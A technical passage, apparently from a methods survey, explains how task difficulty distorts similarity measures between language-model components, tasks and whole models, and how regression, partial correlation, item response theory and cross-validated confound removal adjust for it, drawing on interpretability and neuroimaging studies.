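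The first predictor is the difficulty gap between the two tasks, and the second is their mean difficulty. The variable same(t,u) is 1 if the tasks belong to the same supposed group, such as arithmetic, and 0 otherwise. The constant β₀ captures most of the similarity due to general components, and β₃ estimates how much more similar tasks in the same group are than their difficulty would predict.

Two examples show why the regression needs both difficulty predictors, the gap in difficulty between two tasks (coefficient β₁) and their mean difficulty (β₂). Let d be 0 for easy tasks and 1 for hard ones, and leave out the groups. In the earlier noise example, the similarities are 0.81 for two easy tasks, 0.54 for a mixed pair and 0.36 for two hard tasks. This gives β₁ = −0.045 and β₂ = −0.45, so nearly all of the distortion depends on mean difficulty. Now suppose that all easy tasks use the same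 20 components and all hard tasks use those 20 plus the same 60 others. The similarities are then 1, 0.25 and 1, which gives β₁ = −0.75 and β₂ = 0, so the distortion depends entirely on the gap.

The usual standard errors are wrong for such a regression because the pairs are not independent. The 46 tasks form 46 × 45/2 = 1,035 unordered pairs, and each task appears in 45 of them. One badly measured task therefore lowers 45 similarities, but the standard formula treats these as 45 separate pieces of evidence. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the group labels among the 46 tasks, recomputing which pairs share a group, and refitting the regression. This is repeated thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a β₃ at least as large as the one from the real labels. Shuffling the 1,035 pairs themselves would destroy the dependence that the test has to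 preserve.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a regression of this kind on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks belong to four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). For each task, they estimated the effect of every MLP neuron and kept the top 0.1%. The average Jaccard overlap between these sets was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

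Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people, so they tested whether the wording of the prompts could explain this. Their regression used two predictors, whether two tasks belong to the same domain and how similar their prompts are. The coefficient for domain was positive with all four measures of prompt similarity (p < 0.001, from 10,000 shuffles of the domains). It was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures, but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, which capture meaning best. Shuffling the domains also breaks the link between domain and wording, so these p-values may be somewhat too small.

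The same approach would help with another result from Kryvosheieva and colleagues. In Gemma-3-4B, the units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with similar syntax, across 1,586 pairs drawn from 57 languages. In a larger set of 90 languages, Serbo-Croatian and Czech overlapped most, at 72%, while Tamil and Breton had no overlap. Gemma may be poor at Breton. Its Breton units would then be noisy and overlap little with those of any language. Adding the model's accuracy in both languages to the regression would test this.

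### Overlapping components and separate neurons

The studies by Li and Subramani and by Han and colleagues seem to reach opposite conclusions. Li and Subramani studied models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, that estimate effects from gradients. With EAP-IG, circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits from the two methods for the same task had an index of only 0.23. The overlap between tasks fits Li and Subramani's earlier result that a task depended hardly more on its own circuit than on another task's.

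Han and colleagues replaced the top neurons' activations with those from a version of the problem that has a different answer. They always tested a task other than the one used to choose the neurons. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where it was not statistically significant on its own.

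Both studies limited the influence of difficulty without including it in a regression. Han and colleagues used only problems that the model solved in both versions, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Average accuracy was also similar across the domains, from 81% to 85%, although another passage gives 77% for social reasoning. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to have created the four groups. It could still affect individual pairs of tasks, because a model can solve two tasks equally often but with different margins.

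Noise may also differ between the domains, since the number of problems per task ranges from 204 to 2,664. Two of the three smallest tasks are social, which might partly explain why that domain has the lowest internal overlap, 8.6%. Han and colleagues could check most of this with their existing data by adding the difficulty gap and mean difficulty to their regression on 1,035 pairs and measuring split-half overlap for each task.

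One of their controls shows how much the result may depend on difficulty. GPT-2 small handled the language tasks but solved only 3% to 9% of the reasoning problems in both versions, and its neurons did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the division comes from the ability to solve the tasks, not from the prompts. That is plausible, but estimates of which neurons matter may also be less meaningful when a model fails, and similar tasks would then look unrelated for the reason given in the noise example.

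Li and Subramani's tasks vary more in difficulty, with baseline accuracies from 57% to 100%. However, their main test compares how much removing different circuits damages the same task, so difficulty is held constant. Headroom can't create a difference in this test, but it can hide one. If removing any one of the circuits leaves a model unable to do the task, the task's own circuit will seem no more important than the others.

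Granularity explains much of the contrast between the two studies. When Li and Subramani switched from components to neurons, with the same tasks, models and methods, the extra damage from removing a task's own circuit rose from 0.7 to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and from 5.4 to 26.8 with RelP. An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing any of its neurons. Circuit size can't explain the result for neurons, because in Gemma-2-2B, removing the 173 neurons of the ARC-Challenge circuit lowered accuracy on that task by more than half, while removing the other tasks' circuits, which average about 2,600 neurons, lowered it by roughly 30%.

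However, changing the unit from components to neurons also changes how much of the model is removed. A circuit of components in Gemma-2-2B includes most of the MLP blocks, and so most of the model's neurons, while a circuit of neurons includes about 1% of them. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the circuit for addition was specific to addition in most models. Some of the apparent lack of specificity may therefore come from removing too much of the model.

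Han and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since the division between domains weakened as they selected more neurons. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as between them. With the top 5%, the ratio was 1.4, because overlap between domains had risen to 10.2%. Random sets of that size would overlap by only about 2.6%, so different domains share many of the added neurons, more than chance would explain.

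The two teams also judge similar numbers by different standards. Li and Subramani describe their neuron circuits as barely overlapping, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except the two ARC sets. Han and colleagues consider an average of 0.129 within domains substantial because the average between domains is 0.03.

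## Measuring difficulty and regressing it out

To regress out difficulty, a researcher has to choose a measure of each task's difficulty and a function that relates effects to that measure. The simplest choices are baseline accuracy and a straight line, but there are alternatives to both.

### Choosing a difficulty variable

| Difficulty variable | Whose difficulty it measures | Computed from the same runs as the effects? |
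|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | The model under study | Usually |
| Log-probability margin | The model under study | Usually |
| Other models' failure rate | Those other models | No |
| Item response theory estimate | The people or models who took the test | Only if the model under study was one of them |
| Human success rate | The people who tried the task | No |
| Structural measure, such as number of steps | Nobody's in particular | No |

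Baseline accuracy is the natural choice when the main concern is headroom. It is less useful near 100%, where a model may score 99% on two tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. The log-probability margin can still separate these tasks because it can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%. It is the log-probability the model gives the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, averaged over a task's questions.

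Both variables normally come from the run of the intact model, so they share any luck in the baseline score with every effect. One remedy is to split each task's questions in half, and to take the difficulty variable from one half and the effects from the other. (The noise that remains in the difficulty variable causes a different problem.)

Measuring difficulty by other models' failure rate avoids the shared error without splitting the data, but it may not reflect how hard a task is for the model being studied. Recent models would easily solve Huang's additions, so the task would be rated easy even though GPT-2 small has no headroom on it.

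Human success rates have a similar drawback, and they also depend on who tried each problem. If only strong contestants attempt a problem, most of them may solve it, and it will look easy. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability that person i answers question q correctly is

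P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(q)·[θ(i) − b(q)]))

where θ(i) is the person's ability, b(q) is the question's difficulty, and k(q) is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If k is 1, someone one unit above it has a 73% chance and someone one unit below it has a 27% chance. A problem that only strong contestants tried gets a higher b than its success rate suggests, because the formula takes their ability into account. The "people" can also be language models, in which case b measures difficulty for those models.

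Structural measures, such as the number of steps in a calculation, need no runs, but they rely on someone's idea of what makes a task hard. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such ideas on AI agents that operate web pages. (Its components are controls such as sliders and date pickers, not parts of a network.) GPT-5.2 Pro wrote specifications for 2,910 short tasks and rated their intended difficulty on seven scales, such as how much precision they require. A finished page can be harder or easier than its specification implies, perhaps because it is cluttered, so Guan and colleagues also computed a realised difficulty by replaying a person's recorded actions on each page and measuring 24 features, such as the size and spacing of the targets.

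Of the intended scales, required precision predicted the agents' failures best, with a correlation of 0.44. This accounts for only about 19% of the variance in failure, so regressing on it would leave most of the differences in difficulty in place. The scale for how deeply a control is nested in menus and panels correlated with failure at 0.41 when agents worked from screenshots alone, but at 0.05 when they had a richer set of tools. The number of steps could even be misleading. Agents succeeded less than 60% of the time on nine kinds of control that a person can operate in at most two steps, and only 24% of the time on resizing table columns.

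In comparisons of components, the studied model's performance is usually the best measure of difficulty to start with, because headroom and the logistic curve both depend on that model's accuracy. Repeating the analysis with a measure of difficulty from outside the model helps to show whether the result comes from errors in the baseline.

### Difficulty inside the model

Models also represent difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes to predict a problem's difficulty from a weighted sum of a model's activations. They studied 60 models and trained the probes on 500 problems from each of several collections. The difficulty scores for competition maths came from item response theory applied to human attempts, and those for GSM8K came from the success rates of language models. On held-out problems, the best probe's predictions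 had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the scores for competition maths, 0.81 with human-based scores for programming contests, and 0.58 with the scores for GSM8K.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other language models. But the human and model-based scores cover different problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scores' source. GSM8K problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, and a narrower range by itself lowers a correlation. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat human and model-based scores as interchangeable.

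The encoded difficulty can also affect behaviour. In a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, steering along the probe's direction towards "easy" raised accuracy and made answers shorter, partly because the model stopped repeating one word until it ran out of space. Lugoloobi and Russell tested steering on only this model. But if components read and pass on information about difficulty, some of what a regression removes may be part of how the model works. Whether to remove it depends on the question being studied.

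A probe could also supply a difficulty variable for tasks that no human has attempted. It uses the activations of the model under study but not the model's answers, so its predictions would not share the chance variation in the baseline score.

### The residual procedure

For a difficulty variable x, the regression line a + bx for a component's fingerprint has

b = Σ(x − x̄)(e − ē) / Σ(x − x̄)² and a = ē − b·x̄

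where e is the component's effect on a task and the bars denote averages over tasks. The researcher then correlates the residuals from one component's line with those from another's.

In the example with eight tasks, x is 90 for the four easy tasks and 50 for the four hard ones. For component A, b = 640/3,200 = 0.2 and a = 10 − 0.2 × 70 = −4, so the line predicts a loss of 14 points on the easy tasks and 6 on the hard ones. B has the same line because its average losses are the same. C loses 10 points on average at both levels of difficulty, so its line is flat at 10. The residuals are:

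| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The adjustment lowers the correlation between A and B from 0.80 to 0 and raises the correlation between A and C from 0.45 to 1. The correlation between B and C stays at 0. C therefore replaces B as the component most similar to A. Adjusting for difficulty can raise a similarity as well as lower it. Here, A's dependence on difficulty was masking a pattern that A shares with C.

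The same numbers follow from the three raw correlations, without computing any residuals. The partial correlation of A and B given x is

r(A,B | x) = [r(A,B) − r(A,x)·r(B,x)] / √{[1 − r(A,x)²]·[1 − r(B,x)²]}

The partial correlation of A and B given x equals the correlation of their residuals after regressing each on x. The residuals have covariance Cov(A,B) − Cov(A,x)·Cov(B,x)/Var(x) and variances Var(A)·[1 − r(A,x)²] and Var(B)·[1 − r(B,x)²]. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the formula.

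Here, A and B each correlate with baseline accuracy at √0.8 ≈ 0.894, and C correlates with it at 0. For A and B, the numerator is 0.80 − 0.894 × 0.894 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0. For A and C, the numerator is 0.447 − 0 = 0.447. The denominator is √(0.2 × 1) = 0.447, so the partial correlation is 1.

The intercept a is essential. Without it, the line would predict an effect of zero for any task with a baseline accuracy of zero. In the example, leaving it out would give correlations of 0.22 between A and B and 0.16 between A and C. With an intercept, the residuals always average zero, so their cosine similarity equals their correlation. This solves the earlier problem that any two lists of positive effects have a high cosine.

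Lugoloobi and Russell used the same procedure to remove the influence of training time. They saved their maths model at every step of reinforcement learning and trained new probes on each version. Because accuracy and probe quality can both change during training, they regressed each on the training step and compared the residuals. When a version's probe for human difficulty was better than its training step predicted, its accuracy also tended to be higher than predicted. For the GSM8K scores, the relation was weakly negative (p = 0.022). The p-values for these relations are probably too small, because successive versions of one model are not independent. A straight line may also fit badly, since accuracy peaked at step 43 of 67, and any curvature it misses stays in the residuals.

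### Variants and what they assume

Difficulty may have several aspects, such as baseline accuracy, prompt length and number of answer options. A regression can include them all:

predicted effect = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Regressing out several variables at once assumes that their contributions add up, unless the researcher also includes products of variables. In brain imaging, *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* adjusts for age, sex, weight, head motion, brain size and several other variables, along with the square of age and the product of sex and age. Adjusting for so many variables requires many participants. In a study of components, tasks take the place of participants, and there may be few of them. With eight tasks, six variables and an intercept, the residuals can vary in only one dimension, so the residuals of any two components would have a correlation of exactly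 1 or −1, unless either component's residuals were all zero.

Curved fits drop the assumption of a straight line. Adding the square of baseline accuracy p is often sensible, because the steepness of the logistic curve is proportional to p(1 − p) = p − p². A regression on p and p² can therefore represent both headroom and the logistic curve. It needs tasks at three or more levels of difficulty, so it can't be used on the example.

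Another option is to sort tasks into bins by difficulty and subtract a component's average effect within each bin. This assumes nothing about the shape of the relation between difficulty and effect, but it treats all tasks within a bin as equally hard. In the example, two bins give the same residuals as the regression. A bin with only one task always gives a residual of zero, so narrow bins waste data.

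Matching avoids regression by keeping only tasks of similar difficulty, such as tasks 1 to 4. On those tasks, A and B have a correlation of 0, and A and C have a correlation of 1. Matching makes no assumption about how effects depend on difficulty, but the result may not hold for the discarded tasks. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on physical strength, which would discard much of the data at the high and low ends.

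Matching may also be impossible. In a study of brain activity, Bruera and Poesio (2024, *Family lexicon*) chose names of famous people and places so that the two groups had similar lengths. They couldn't match the names of participants' friends and favourite places this way, so they removed the influence of name length from the recordings afterwards.

Discarding data can even create a bias. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans. Men have larger brains on average, so brain size is a confounder, a variable that influences both things being compared and so makes them correlate. They discarded 40% to 46% of the participants to remove most of the correlation between gender and brain size. Predictions should have become worse, but they often became better. A simulation showed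 that the discarded cases were mostly hard ones, since the classifier would have been wrong about 75% of them but only 20% of the remaining cases.

Similarly, if a researcher matched arithmetic and language tasks on accuracy by dropping the hardest arithmetic tasks and the easiest language tasks, the two groups might look more or less distinct than they really are.

Dividing each effect by the task's headroom gives the share of above-chance performance that the model loses. In the earlier example where removing a component lowered performance by a fifth of the headroom on every task, this gives 0.2 each time, as it should. But the division assumes that damage is proportional to headroom for every component, while a regression estimates a separate slope for each one.

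In the example with eight tasks, if chance is 25%, headroom is 65 points on the easy tasks and 25 on the hard ones. After dividing by headroom, the correlation between A and B is 0.04, close to the regression result, but the correlation between A and C is only 0.61. C loses the same number of points on easy and hard tasks, so division makes it look especially important for the hard ones. Division also magnifies noise where headroom is small. A one-point error is 1.5% of a 65-point headroom but 20% of a 5-point headroom.

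A mixed model can estimate difficulty, general damage and specific effects in one step, from the answers to individual questions. It is a regression that treats some of its coefficients as random draws from a common distribution. One version extends item response theory by treating each damaged copy of the model as a person taking the test:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ(j) − b(q) + s(j,t)

Here θ(j) is the overall ability of the model without component j, b(q) is the difficulty of question q, and s(j,t) is the component's specific effect on t, the task containing q. This effect is negative if removing the component does extra damage on that task. The intact model is also included, with specific effects of zero. Adjusted similarity is the correlation between two components' specific effects.

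This approach works in log-odds, so it accounts for the logistic curve, and it gives less weight to tasks with few questions. But it assumes that general damage lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. It also needs a lot of data or further assumptions, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, each with its own correlation. A researcher comparing only a few components would gain little by using it instead of the simple regression.

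### Removing input similarity from representations

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applied regression to a related problem, comparing the activations of two networks instead of the effects of ablation. Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so their activations can't be correlated directly. Researchers instead give both networks the same n inputs, compute an n × n matrix for each network showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and compare the two matrices.

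Representational similarity analysis (RSA) usually correlates matrices of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes a normalized overlap between matrices of similarities, such as the products of centred activations. In both methods, each matrix entry corresponds to a pair of inputs, just as each entry in a fingerprint corresponds to a task.

The confounder is the similarity of the inputs themselves. Two nearly identical pictures will produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even one with random weights. Cui and colleagues therefore computed a third matrix, K₀, from the raw inputs and regressed it out of each network's matrix K:

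dK = K − αK₀, where α = Σ(K₀·K) / Σ(K₀²)

The sums run over all entries of the matrices. Deconfounded RSA (dRSA) is the rank correlation between the two networks' residual matrices. CKA requires matrices without negative eigenvalues, but subtraction can produce some. For deconfounded CKA (dCKA), Cui and colleagues therefore set the negative eigenvalues to zero and rescaled the rest.

Their formula has no intercept. This makes no difference to CKA if the activations and inputs are centred, because the entries of each matrix then average zero. But the distances in RSA are all positive, so the residuals can still be correlated with the input distances, just as omitting the intercept left A and B with a correlation of 0.22.

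Cui and colleagues took ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and made two random versions by adding strong noise to every weight. On 20 pictures, the first layers of the random versions had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version fine-tuned on similar pictures had a lower CKA, 0.95, although they should have much more in common. The adjustment reversed the ranking, as it did for A, B and C, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

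A larger test compared the original network with 50 others trained from scratch on different pictures, and counted how many pairs were clearly more similar than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, CKA identified none of the pairs when the random networks came from adding noise, and 28% when they came from shuffling the weights. Deconfounded CKA identified all of them in both cases. From the fifth block on, neither measure identified more than 4%. The trained networks may really differ there, since they learned to recognize different things, or a regression may no longer be able to simply subtract the influence of the inputs.

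Cui and colleagues also tested curved fits and found that adding higher powers of input similarity explained little more, especially in the early layers.

The other benefits varied in size. For a language model fine-tuned on data in one of four languages, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the training data from −0.36 to 0.92. It hardly improved the prediction of which image networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted pictures, raising the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145. The comparison with random networks is the most convincing evidence because the right answer is known in advance.

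### Fitting the regression on training data only

So far, the regression has used all the tasks. This is fine for describing how similar two lists of residuals are, but it can cause serious errors when a researcher trains a predictor on some tasks and tests it on others. For example, a researcher might use regression to remove difficulty from each neuron's fingerprint, then train a classifier to identify a task's domain from its profile of effects across 1,000 neurons.

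Snoek and colleagues discovered the problem when they regressed brain size out of the scans of all 217 participants before training a classifier to predict gender. Its predictions were then often significantly worse than chance, which successful adjustment should not cause. In simulations with no real signal, accuracy fell further below 50% as the number of features grew and as the confounder became more strongly correlated with the category being predicted. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, the classifier got every case wrong.

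This happens because a regression on all the data makes the residuals exactly uncorrelated with the confounder across the whole sample. If a feature's residuals happen to rise with brain size among the training participants, they have to fall with brain size among the test participants. Since brain size is correlated with gender, the classifier learns a relation that is reversed in the test data. With more features, it can learn more of these relations.

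The solution is to estimate a and b from the training data alone and use them for both sets. For a study of components, the residual on a test task would be

residual = measured effect − (a_train + b_train·x_test)

The researcher repeats this for each division into training and test tasks. This method is called cross-validated confound regression. When Snoek and colleagues used it, their classifier predicted gender better than chance but less well than without adjustment, as one would expect if brain size had been helping it. In the simulations without a signal, accuracy stayed at 50%.

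In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on recordings of resting brain activity. Using data from 377 people, they estimated how well a model could predict sex after adjusting for brain size and age, then tested it on 54 others. Both methods removed the linear influence of the confounders, but the cross-validated estimates were closer to the model's performance on the new people. When the new people came from a study with a different scanner and a much wider range of ages, the results were mixed for every way they tried of adjusting the new data. Lines fitted on one suite of tasks may likewise be wrong for a suite with a different range of difficulty.

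## How published conclusions changed after adjustment

No published study appears to report both raw and difficulty-adjusted similarity for the same components of a language model. The closest evidence comes from studies that have the same statistical structure but compare other things, such as whole models, benchmark questions or the blocks of an image network.

Some studies of components control for shared factors other than difficulty. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. In one task the model calculates "2 * 1 + 3", in another it calculates the same expression written in words, and in a third it only spells the expression out. The two calculation tasks had similar circuits despite their different vocabulary, while calculating and spelling out had different circuits despite the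 identical expression. Wording therefore can't explain which circuits are similar, but difficulty might, at least in this comparison, since calculating is presumably harder than transcribing.

*Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) intervened on the layers of vision-language models and measured how sensitive each of nearly 100 tasks was to each layer. A task's profile is its list of sensitivities, and tasks that require similar abilities had similar profiles. A hundred tasks form 4,950 pairs, which would be plenty for a regression of profile similarity on each pair's difficulty gap and mean difficulty.

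A diagram by Han and colleagues comes closest to showing an adjusted similarity. Before drawing the overlaps between their 46 tasks, they rescaled the overlap matrix so that every row and column had the same sum. If noise halves a hard task's overlap with every other task, the rescaling corrects this by multiplying that task's row and column back up. It can't correct a distortion that depends on the gap in difficulty between two tasks, because that gap differs from pair to pair. Overlap in the diagram is still dense within domains and sparse between them, but the average overlaps they report are not rescaled.

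### Agreement that mostly disappears

Researchers studying "monoculture" test whether AI models make the same mistakes more often than independent systems would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The study found substantially more agreement than that, especially between the more accurate models.

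This measure accounts for the models' accuracy but treats all questions alike. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all questions are equally hard and the models' errors are independent, both models are right on 49% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. If errors are independent within each half, both models are right on 55% of questions, and their lists of right and wrong answers correlate at 0.30.

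In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much of the reported agreement between models comes from differences in question difficulty. They used 72 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection, and 451 models' answers to 11,994 harder questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They fitted two versions of item response theory to each set, one with the same difficulty for every question and one with a separate difficulty for each. They then subtracted the predicted probability of a correct answer from the actual result (1 or 0) and correlated these residuals between models.

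The correlations were strong when every item had the same difficulty, and slightly higher than under two earlier measures. They were much weaker when items had separate difficulties, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Jo and colleagues present the correlations as heat maps, without averages, so the change is hard to summarize in a single number. The results were similar whether they treated each question or each answer option as an item.

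The negative values may reflect how Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulties rather than unusual diversity among the models. The estimates came from the same models' answers, so the residuals on any one question tend to cancel out across models. Subtracting the average score of 72 independent models from each model's score would by itself produce correlations of about −1/71, or −0.014.

The weak correlations also don't prove that there is little monoculture, because their size depends on which models are used to estimate difficulty. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The forests differed only in their settings and random starting points, so they should make similar mistakes. But when Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from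 the forests alone, the correlations between the forests' residuals were no more than noise. The correlations grew as they added two logistic regressions, 15 small neural networks and finally 25 artificial models that were right at random. Similarly, OpenAI's models in HELM showed almost no excess agreement when analyzed on their own, but more when the analysis included other companies' models.

If every forest misjudges the same person, the analysis counts the shared mistake as part of how hard that person is to classify. The same would happen in a study of model components if it measured a task's difficulty by the average damage from ablating the components being compared.

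Jo and colleagues also prove that statistics alone can't determine whether models are independent, because any pattern of right and wrong answers is compatible with independent models if the analysis allows the questions enough hidden properties. In the extreme case, each model's probability of success on each question is either 0 or 1, and the residuals are all zero. In both sets of results, the residual correlations approached zero as they raised the number of dimensions of ability towards 64.

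A researcher has to decide in advance which shared factors the adjustment may remove. With two dimensions of ability, the HELM models fell almost on a line that followed their overall accuracy, so it remains unclear whether HELM shows monoculture. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that tended to match the models' families and developers, but not their accuracy or the type of question. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there, since the term includes common origin. The original claim about the Hugging Face models is therefore weaker after adjustment but still stands.

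### Correlations that shrink

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimation, in which a model makes a rough estimate of some quantity. Across 105 pairs of models, the average errors on each question correlated at 0.827. The correlation fell to 0.689 after the study removed the linear trend with the magnitude of the correct answer, which may be related to difficulty but is not a measure of it.

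Much of this drop comes from a few questions with extremely large or small answers. Using methods that limit the influence of such questions, such as rank correlation, the study found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 before removing the trend and 0.60 to 0.69 afterwards. Magnitude therefore explains little of the agreement on ordinary questions. Mistakes in the answer key also explain little. The study flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and leaving them out changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

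In the same study, a shared factor completely explained a correlation between separate answers from the same model. After the study subtracted each model's average error on each question, the remaining errors in Qwen3-8B still correlated at up to 0.65. This happened because different runs had used different versions of the prompt, so answers from the same run shared the effect of their prompt. When the study subtracted the average for each combination of question and run, the correlations in all models were between −0.01 and 0.03. A study of components could create the same problem by ablating some heads with one prompt template and the rest with another.

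Difficulty can also make a model seem better at judging its own answers. A standard measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and the two kinds are equally common. A method that gives every easy question high confidence and every hard one low confidence, without looking at the answers, has an AUROC of 0.74.

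*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, XConf, that probably benefits from this. After a model answers a question and states its confidence, XConf finds 50 earlier answers that the model gave to similar tasks with similar confidence, and calculates how many were right. The model then sees this record and states its confidence again, and XConf averages the two numbers. In tests on nine benchmarks with four models, XConf's AUROC was at least as high as that of a common alternative in 23 of 24 comparisons. The alternative generates ten answers to each question and checks how well they agree.

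XConf's records seem to contain a lot of information about task difficulty. A record borrowed from another model usually worked almost as well as the model's own, which is what we would expect if records mainly show which tasks are hard for all models. Borrowed records failed where the models made different errors. For a user who wants to know which answers to check, it doesn't matter whether the confidence comes from difficulty. But showing that a model can recognize its own mistakes would require comparing right and wrong answers to equally hard questions.

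### Results that hold

Some groupings remain when researchers hold difficulty roughly constant. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepCore, which chooses a small sample of questions that predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark. RepCore takes the activations of ten models at the last token of each answer and maps them into a shared 32-dimensional space. It learns this mapping by predicting whether each answer is right. It then averages over the models to give each question one position in the space.

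The researchers examined these positions for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 6,511 reasoning questions of many types. The direction in which the positions varied most had a rank correlation of about 0.46 with difficulty, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. When the researchers sorted the questions into bins by difficulty, the questions within the bins still grouped strongly by subtask, with an effect size of about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

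Difficulty therefore can't be the main reason for the grouping. Wording could be the main reason, because questions in the same subtask tend to follow the same template and the activations may reflect the template. The correlation with difficulty also comes partly from the method, since RepCore trains the space to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A result can also persist after adjustment because the difficulty variable measures difficulty poorly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models classified the same items repeatedly and rated each item's difficulty. The models' errors varied more between items than independent errors would. Adjusting for the ratings removed 0% to 35% of this excess variance, and less than 15% for four of the six models with usable data.

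This is weak evidence that difficulty hardly matters, because the models rated almost every item as easy. One put all 250 items at level one or two, and another put 181 of 244 at level one. The ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.31 with how often a model's classifications disagreed with the human label. Adjusting for ratings that vary so little can't remove much of the effect of difficulty, however large that effect is.

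In one study of image-network components, difficulty made little difference in the first place. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two ResNets in *Do ResNets Route?*. Each block in a ResNet adds its output to a running sum, much as transformer layers do. They switched the blocks on and off in every possible combination, which took 256 runs per image for the 8 blocks of ResNet-18, on 10,000 images, and 65,536 runs per image for the 16 blocks of ResNet-34, on 1,000 images.

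From these runs they calculated interactions, the part of a group's effect that no smaller group within it can account for. For two blocks, with all others switched off, this is

interaction = v(both on) − v(only the first on) − v(only the second on) + v(both off)

where v is, for example, the network's score for the class it predicts when intact. If the score is 1 with both blocks off, 2 with either one on and 6 with both on, the interaction is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. Each block adds 1 on its own, and the other 3 points require both.

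Yan and colleagues measured interaction complexity as the average number of blocks per interaction, weighted by interaction strength. The weight peaked at groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. Average complexity changed little with image difficulty, although the networks relied on different interactions for different images and classes.

If neither of two measurements is correlated with difficulty, regressing out difficulty leaves the correlation between them unchanged. But this measure of complexity may miss some effects of difficulty because it depends only on each interaction's share of the total. If every interaction were half as strong on a hard image as on an easy one, the measured complexity would be the same for both. Constant complexity also doesn't mean that the same blocks matter for easy and hard images. Comparing the strongest interactions on easy images with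 those on hard ones would test directly whether they do.

### Similarity that varies with difficulty

Two models can also be more similar at some levels of difficulty than at others. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the activations of 14 language models on 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. They measured a problem's difficulty by how many of the models solved it. On the 201 hard problems, which at most four models solved, CKA averaged 0.897 over all 91 pairs of models. On the 224 easy problems, which at least ten models solved, it averaged 0.830. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters hardly changed the result.

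The result differed between benchmarks:

| | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |
| All four together | +0.067 |

The four separate differences average only 0.02, so part of the overall difference may come from the mix of benchmarks among the hard and easy problems. A set that combines very different kinds of problems can have a high CKA just because every model separates those kinds.

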